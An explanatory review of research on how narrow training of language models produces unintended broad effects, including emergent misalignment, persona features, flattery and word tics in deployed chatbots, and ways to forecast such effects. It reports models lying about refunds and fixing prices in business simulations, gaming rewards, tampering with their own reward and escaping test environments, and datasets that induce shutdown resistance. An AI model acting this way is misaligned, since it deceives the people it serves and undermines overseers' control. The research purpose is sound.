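Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They picked 126 promising features by hand, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most effective fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from the same pool had almost no effect. But subtracting a feature that caused misalignment when added didn't always remove the misalignment, so the features that can produce the behaviour aren't necessarily the ones through which fine-tuning produces it.

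Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found fan pages about villains, stories of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Training on those pages, cleaned up and formatted as answers to questions, produced almost no coherent misalignment. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training Gemma 3 27B on these produced a rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random pages. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one, and that web pages do this badly because they don't sound like an assistant.

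They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on text written by people. Zhang and colleagues seem to have done so with chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones caused some too. Popular chemistry answers give a model no obvious reason to act like a villain, so part of their effect probably has another cause, such as the loss of earlier safety training.

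Nadaf's study is the most direct test of whether personas cause the spread. Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore reflected how the speaker was described. The differences pointed in similar directions for all four subjects tested, including code, before any harmful fine-tuning.

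Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. When Nadaf instead removed them after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third.

Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. The directions might cause bad advice to spread from one subject to others, or the model might need them to give bad advice at all, in which case there was nothing to spread. Nadaf tested only one model and acknowledges that the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

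If a model treats bad examples as evidence about the speaker, the reason for those examples should matter. Nadaf found a small effect of this kind in the first training step, where insecure code pushed the model towards misalignment about 7% harder than the same code with an educational purpose. After 375 steps the difference was no longer visible in the model's answers, and if anything the educational version was worse.

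Evidence about a speaker should also be more convincing when it comes from several subjects, so Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Compared with training on one subject, this had a slightly larger effect on one measure and a smaller effect on another, and it didn't reliably increase the share of misaligned answers.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on plain wrong answers with models trained on answers to the same kinds of question in the voice of an evil assistant. Training on the evil voice caused far more misalignment on other subjects but left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while training on wrong answers lowered those scores. Loss of ability is therefore an unlikely cause of the misalignment. The comparison is weaker evidence for the persona explanation, because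 training on openly malicious answers is a much less narrow change than training on wrong ones.

### Behaviours linked by documents

If pretraining creates these links, it should be possible to create a new one deliberately and observe its effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with invented characters. One, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends.

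Researchers first trained a model on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories, about a character with two particular behaviours. The model showed neither behaviour afterwards. They then trained it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviours. The other behaviour also appeared, in 23% to 93% of answers to questions about it, across three characters and two models with 9 billion and 20 billion weights. Without the documents, the models learned only the behaviour shown in the questions and answers.

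The table gives further results for the smaller model. The fourth column shows results when the second stage taught two alternatives to the character's own behaviour, for example a love of cats or eagles instead of owls. The fifth shows results when an instruction in the prompt replaced the second stage.

| Character | Trained behaviour | Linked behaviour | Linked behaviour after training on alternatives | Linked behaviour after a prompt |
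|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 0% and 9% | 56% |
| Quanquer | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% and 10% | 47% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 4% and 0% | 45% |

The links also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky, although no document mentioned the two together. Across the three characters, the last behaviour in the chain appeared in 64% to 100% of answers.

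This is a good explanation of how harmless training could have harmful effects, and of why training a model on old bird names makes it respond as if it were in the 19th century. However, the invented links were unusually strong. The instructions for writing the documents described the pair of behaviours as a marker of the character, and Quanquer studies quantum mechanics *in order to* conquer humanity. Links in real pretraining data are looser and compete with many others, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect persists at the scale of real pretraining.

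In one of their tests, steering the model towards the trained behaviour also brought out the linked one. This could mean that the two behaviours had similar directions in the activations. They removed the part the directions shared and steered again, and the linked behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. Overlap between the directions at one layer therefore doesn't fully explain the link, although later layers could still connect them.

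### One persona or many local changes?

Li and colleagues think the persona account is largely wrong. They argue that if fine-tuning switched on a general evil persona, a fine-tuned model should behave like one that has been told to be evil. When they told four models to act maliciously, they found no consistent relation between harm and distance from the training data. The correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. After the same models were trained on insecure code, the correlation averaged −0.75.

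That is good evidence against a persona that is either fully on or fully off, but weaker evidence against one that some prompts bring out more than others, which is how Hahm and colleagues' links behaved. The instructed models were also much more harmful overall, with an average score of 50 out of 100 compared with 28, so an instruction may simply have a stronger effect everywhere.

The form of the training data matters more than a pure persona account would suggest. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. On average, the misalignment rate was about half as high when the data looked like code. They also calculated the direction in which each dataset had moved a model's activations. In an Olmo model with 32 billion weights, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but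 those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Subtracting the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas subtracting the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

This can be compatible with Nadaf's finding that code shares its persona directions with other subjects. A model could represent recklessness the same way across subjects and still change differently when it learns from code than when it learns from advice. Nadaf took the directions from a model before harmful training, so they show how it represents a reckless speaker, while Li and colleagues measured what training changed. When Nadaf compared models after training, the datasets were medical, financial and sports advice, which Li and colleagues also found to be alike.

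Differences in behaviour also suggest that "the evil persona" is at best shorthand for several partly related changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which bad behaviours they showed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced the pattern of any of the trained models.

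Some of the evidence for a persona switch may also have simpler explanations. Wang and colleagues found that 35 training steps on correct health advice almost removed the misalignment that a model had acquired from insecure code, as one would expect if a single switch controlled the behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly rapid recoveries in its own experiments and attributes them largely to the length of the answers in the training data. It also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

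The accounts can be combined fairly easily. A persona would be one example of a direction that many answers share, and it would be easy for fine-tuning to use because the model learned it in pretraining. Researchers still disagree about how general the shared part is, which affects what a developer should test. If training the hospital assistant on leaflets from the 1980s brings forward one persona, the assistant should sound dated on every subject, and a few questions about computers or politics would reveal the problem. If the change instead depends on similarity to the training data, the outdated answers should cluster around questions like those in the leaflets, and the same few questions could easily miss them. On present evidence, the second pattern is the safer one to plan for, because the effect was strongest near the training data in all 12 of Li and colleagues' comparisons.

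## Has this happened in deployed models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that training aimed at one behaviour changed another in models they had released. To isolate a cause, a developer would train the model twice, with and without the suspected part of the training, and compare the results. Most published explanations for released models lack this comparison and instead combine a few measurements with a good deal of inference.

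### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI said there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

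A week after the update, OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, newer data and an extra reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

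Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem when combined. Suppose, in an invented example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while two new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If one new reward is added at 15% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores 0.095 points higher overall. If both are added at 15% each, the main reward keeps only 70% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores 0.01 points higher. Not all of OpenAI's changes were rewards, but the example shows why testing changes one at a time can miss a problem.

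OpenAI had tested the combined model as well. Its standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial counted thumbs-up clicks, which is much the same thing the model's training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

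OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed any improvements the update had made.

The difference between the two versions is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't identify which part was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither statement includes how often the model gave sycophantic answers before or after the update. The explanation is still plausible, because Ibrahim and colleagues found in controlled experiments that training models for warmth made them more likely to accept a user's mistakes.

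### Goblins

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this style, but the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming until GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger one.

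Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, they had about 78 times as many mentions as other answers did. The playful instructions explain some of that gap. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

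That still didn't explain the one-third of mentions that came from outside the Nerdy style. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, so it tracked mentions during training with and without those instructions. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the reward had affected only the Nerdy style, only the rate with those instructions would have risen.

OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. Ren and colleagues' formula makes this quite likely, since it predicts that raising the probability of a word after one prompt will also raise it after prompts with similar activations. The measurements show that the reward favoured goblins, but something else in the same training could have raised the rate in both conditions. OpenAI doesn't report a run without the reward, so it's unclear how much of the wider habit the reward caused.

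The habit also seems to have returned through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, including some that mentioned goblins out of place. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

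OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. They fell because people were no longer using the Nerdy instructions; the model's weights had not changed. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

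The fix meant giving up one product feature and came too late for a whole model generation, even though this side effect was about as easy to measure as any can be. Counting the word "goblin" in millions of conversations is much easier than counting instances of dishonesty.

### Business skills and dishonesty

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, such as other AI systems that try to cheat it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and that Anthropic therefore left it out of the next model. The card does not quantify the contribution.

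Outside testing shows the effect of the removal more clearly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to end with as much money as possible. Opus 4.7 and two other recent Claude models had deceived others to make money, for example by lying about having paid refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of this deception in Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices with competitors, but less often.

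Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running the shop. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic attributed both weaknesses to the removal and said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the misconduct.

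Training a model to resist scams would plausibly also make it better at negotiating, and perhaps more willing to bluff. But Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and some of its failures had little to do with honesty or scams. For example, it often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was reasoning too much. At the highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled its limited working memory and forced it to condense its notes more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. So a memory problem probably caused part of the drop in performance that seemed to come from removing the training.

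The improvement in honesty is also uncertain. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had shown similar deception, but Anthropic's explanation of the business training mentions only Opus 4.7. If the other two models did not have that training, something else can cause the same behaviour. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, its written reasoning tended to mention the risk of punishment, while older Claude models had more often mentioned ethics. A model that is honest because it expects to be caught may deceive when it doesn't expect to be.

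Later Claude models did not keep the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes too, and it broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for a GPT model. These results fit the idea that commercial skill and dishonesty are hard to separate in training, but they can't show what training caused the behavior.

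### Cheating on coding tasks

The most controlled evidence concerns reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained research models, not intended for release, on coding tasks from the company's real reinforcement learning. They first told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents. Models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

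MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment mostly didn't appear. This suggests that whether cheating leads to wider misalignment depends on how the model interprets the cheating. Jose and Stastny's coding exercise gave a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B.

Outsiders have had only partial success in reproducing the spread. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used four open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion weights. They built coding tasks with three loopholes, trained the models on them, and repeated the training with the loopholes closed as a control. This control is close to ideal because the only difference is whether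 the model can cheat.

When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. With about 70,000 synthetic documents in place of the prompt, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how often those models gave misaligned answers afterwards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Olmo model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five tests |
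|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| 7 billion weights, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| 32 billion weights, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 32 billion weights, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the effect came from a single test, in which the model could blame a colleague. The increase over the comparison runs was clear for the larger model but less clear for the smaller one, because the smaller model drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the loopholes closed. In the larger Olmo model, the documents alone had also raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning.

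The inoculation result didn't clearly carry over either. Golechha and colleagues trained the smallest model with six versions of the instructions, and on two of the tests, the model was most misaligned after training with versions meant to inoculate it. This is weak evidence against the method because they ran each version only once, with a KL penalty that may have limited misalignment in general.

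Anthropic has since found related problems in its production training. During reinforcement learning in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes in its code to "the reviewer". It had learned this from tasks that mentioned a reviewer but also did it in tasks that didn't, much as mentions of goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy instructions. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

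The company made a larger repair in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for faults ranging from loopholes to misconfiguration, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real sets of tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

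This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence that cheating on real training tasks can cause serious misconduct in a large model. It is slightly weaker than the comparison by Golechha and colleagues, because any long training on the same 80 sets might have changed the model somewhat, even with the loopholes closed. The training also concentrated the faulty tasks, whereas ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic only suspects that faulty tasks contributed to misconduct by its released models.

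During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that its surroundings were real. In September 2026, Anthropic searched the training data of its models back to the Claude 4 series for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, so the rewards were probably not encouraging them directly. Adding more training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced the behaviour, although Anthropic still could not say where it had come from.

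## Can side effects be predicted before a model is released?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly traced strange behaviour in a finished model back to its likely cause. A warning before release would be more useful, and could come from the training data, the model's internals before training, or tests on the trained model.

### Reading the training data

Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict what training on insecure code would do, but that was a single dataset. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied prediction on a much larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary fine-tuning data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Most have about 150 questions and answers. The search targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, getting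 upset at criticism and treating drink-driving as normal.

One of the drink-driving datasets opens with questions about dinner recipes and how to explain addition to a child. A model trained on it told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home".

AI models judged how strong, natural and surprising each dataset was:

| Property | How the researchers measured it | Result |
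|---|---|---|
| Effect on behaviour | They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights on the dataset and gave it 75 to 96 prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. | 6,575 of 9,119 candidates raised the score above the original model's likely range |
| Naturalness | GPT-5.6 Terra compared datasets in pairs and chose the one that looked more like real training data. The choices gave each dataset a rating, as in chess. | Many datasets rated as high as real data |
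| Surprise | Three GPT-5.6 models read the dataset, and each picked its effect from a list of eight. | All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets |

Many of the effects are small. The original Qwen model never threatened users in its tests, so a dataset qualified if just three of the trained model's 96 answers were at least faintly threatening. But the effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues trained five more models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect in all five. The figure was 53% for the datasets that all three GPT-5.6 models had got wrong.

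### Researchers against a model

Twenty-five machine-learning researchers then tried to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. Each researcher read eight of them, plus a ninth with an obvious effect as an attention check, and picked one of the eight behaviours for each dataset. Four researchers failed the check. In 63% of trials, the other 21 picked a behaviour that the dataset did cause, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

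Random guessing would have scored 50% on this test, because a typical dataset caused about four of the eight behaviours and any of them counted as correct. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The 86% also overstates how well the model judged individual datasets. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually chose resisting shutdown, which 43 of the 64 datasets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. The model was still clearly better than the researchers, since it also had a large lead on the stricter count.

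Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets so that equal numbers had fooled none, one, two or all three of the GPT-5.6 models. On the stricter count, this fixes the average score of the three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at 50%, however good they are. The search had also favoured data that other models judged harmless. The study therefore compares people and a model on the same hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often either would be right about a dataset that a company plans to use.

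AI judges seem reliable enough for measuring the effects, since the scores of two different judges had a correlation of 0.96. They are less reliable for naturalness and surprise. Swapping the order of the two datasets often reversed the naturalness judge's choice, although ratings based on 16 comparisons were fairly stable. The researchers agreed with this judge on 54% of pairs and disagreed on 23%. Their own surprise on learning what a dataset had done correlated only weakly with the surprise score (0.21).

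A more serious problem is that, for some behaviours, training on random, ordinary data was enough to pass the test. A later version of the collection therefore requires a much larger effect than ordinary data produces. Ye and colleagues retrained the small model on 540 datasets from that version, and only 66% passed again. Most of those that failed had shown weak effects the first time.

### Will anything go wrong at all?

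The researchers in that study knew that every dataset had a side effect, but a developer usually doesn't know whether there will be one. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into more than 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on a certain dataset will clearly increase a certain fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. In the test set, the answer was yes about 22% of the time.

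Each forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that only read some of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The model about to be trained scored 0.45 when it made the forecast itself.

A more structured method reached 0.80. An AI agent searches the dataset for anything that might corrupt a model's behaviour and writes a report. Another model uses the report to rate how strongly the data pushes towards each fault, and the highest rating serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data is. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often the fault appeared in other training runs and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The formula gave far more weight to the highest rating than to the rating for the fault being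 predicted, which fits the finding that training on bad examples tends to have broad effects.

In practice, this method would still raise many false alarms. It was right in about 70% of cases when half the cases were faults. If it is equally accurate on faults and non-faults, and 22% of cases are faults, about 60% of its warnings would be false and it would miss 30% of the faults.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 86% against the researchers, did no better than guessing on a balanced set of these questions. The difference is unsurprising because, in the earlier test, the model was told that an effect existed and was given eight options, about half of them correct. Chen and colleagues' version is closer to a developer's situation, but it covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and measures faults with multiple-choice questions.

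### Using the untrained model

Some training data gives a reader nothing to find, such as the number lists that passed on a love of owls. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict such effects from the model's activations. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations at the last token of each. Then they added this average, $\bar h$, to the activations $a$ while the model answered test questions:

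$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\,\bar h$$

This is steering with a direction taken from the dataset, and the setting $\alpha$ controls the steering strength. It took roughly a fifth of the computing time of real training. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 14 billion weights named each favourite. The data did not visibly mention any of them.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
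|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were good for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but a developer can't pick the best strength before knowing the outcome. For now, developers might be able to use the method to predict that a dataset will have some effect, but not how large it will be.

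Activations can also suggest side effects nobody thought to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to preference data and listed the concepts that most clearly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. For Dolci, a widely used open dataset, the list pointed to sycophancy and weaker safeguards, and a model trained on the data did become easier to talk into harmful answers. A person still has to read the list and decide which concepts matter.

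### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Steering also has side effects, which are easier to study systematically because steering needs no training. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others, using 67 behaviours and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. The study used five steering strengths, and a judge model scored about 128,000 answers per model on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others.

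The changes followed a few common patterns. The largest, which accounted for about 64% of the variation, was a trade-off between long, detailed answers and short ones.

Developers sometimes check for side effects by measuring how similar two steering directions are, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects here. One reason is that the effects often aren't mutual. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Each pair of directions has only one similarity value, so it can't predict both results. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict the effect on refusals, so a low value doesn't show that steering is safe.

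Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mostly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours change easily whatever a developer steers. To predict whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, they used

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j \rangle$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering direction for behaviour $i$, and $W$ estimates what that direction becomes several layers later. The probe $r_j$ detects behaviour $j$ at the later layer. A positive result predicts that behaviour $j$ will increase. Fitting $W$ and the probes required at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model and no steering. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

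Fine-tuning also moves activations, so a similar method might work there, but Ong and colleagues tested only steering. Fine-tuning would also be harder to predict, because the developer doesn't know the direction of the change until after training.

### Asking the trained model

The simplest check after training would be to ask the model what has changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, using 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for various purposes. They measured how readily each model complied with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared the results with those of the model before fine-tuning. Then they asked each fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither.

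The models were right 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the model family and the test. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, and always giving the most common answer would have been right 44% to 65% of the time.

Training an add-on to produce these reports helped, but not much on models and categories it hadn't seen. There, the best version was right 56% of the time for Qwen models and 52% for Gemma models, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 48% and 51% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations did about as well in some of the other tests. Self-reports are therefore too unreliable to replace ordinary safety tests.

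### Traces in the activations

Comparing activations works better than asking, at least for very narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same 10,000 web pages, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning. They computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

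They then asked GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them when it had the traces and could ask each model five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had no traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always representing baking, even on pages about something else. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's values, the fine-tuned models did worse on the training documents, and two of the three did better on ordinary web text.

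This explanation also suggests when the method will fail. When the researchers mixed the training text with an equal amount of ordinary text, GPT-5 could on average identify at most the broad subject. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left few traces or none. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that models trained for the same behaviour became harder to interpret when a different process generated the training data.

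The traces mainly show what the training was about, which the developer already knows. They are more useful to someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

### What a developer could check today

Before training on its few hundred refusals, the hospital could have a strong model read them and list possible side effects. This would cost little and help the hospital decide what to test, but if the model found none, that would be weak evidence that the data is safe.

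The hospital could also try the data on a small model first. In Ye and colleagues' collection, 82% of the effects found in a model with 1.7 billion weights also appeared in one with 14 billion. But the hospital needs to know how many of the large model's side effects would have appeared in the small one. The collection can't be used to work that out, because it includes only datasets that had an effect on the small model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, insecure code consistently affected only very large models, so a trial on a small model would probably have missed the effect.

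The most dependable check is to compare the original and trained models on a wide range of prompts. A third version, trained on the same amount of ordinary data, would show which changes come from training on the refusals and which would come from any training. The hospital should test the exact version it plans to release, since side effects can appear in one training run and not in the next.

Such a comparison would probably have caught the flattery in ChatGPT. Counting the words in both versions' answers would also have found the mentions of goblins, which nobody would have thought to test for.

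Rare behaviour would be much harder to catch. If the trained assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, 80 test prompts have only an 8% chance of revealing it. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 prompts, and even those won't help if the behaviour appears only in situations they don't cover. Forecasts from the training data are also least tested for reinforcement learning, which has no finished set of answers to read in advance. Several of the known cases came from reinforcement learning, including the goblins and the cheating on coding tasks.

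## Can better training data or instructions keep a change narrow?

A developer who suspects that a dataset will have side effects can try to prevent them without changing the training method, usually by mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, or adding an instruction that explains the bad ones. Each makes a model look much better in standard tests, but the unwanted behaviour often remains and appears when a prompt resembles the training data.

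### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then drops it at use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it on a toy problem. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose a developer has only this data and wants the capitals but not the Spanish:

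1. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, and leave the questions and answers as they are.
2. Fine-tune on the result in the usual way.
3. Remove the instruction and use the model normally.

When trained without the instruction, GPT-4.1 learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. When trained with it, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When Tan and colleagues asked for capitals during training instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. The separation wasn't perfect, since asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less strongly, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

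The instruction can also appear in only some of the training examples. A model trained on half Spanish and half French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the instruction appeared only in the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

### Why it works

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. For cross-entropy, the push that one training step gives to the correct token is

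$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y$$

where $z_y$ is the raw score the model gives token $y$ and $p_y$ is the probability it gets from that score. Say the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.001 after an English question, and 0.95 when the instruction asks for Spanish. The push towards Spanish then falls from 0.999 to 0.05, about a twentieth. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they stay surprising and the push towards them stays strong.

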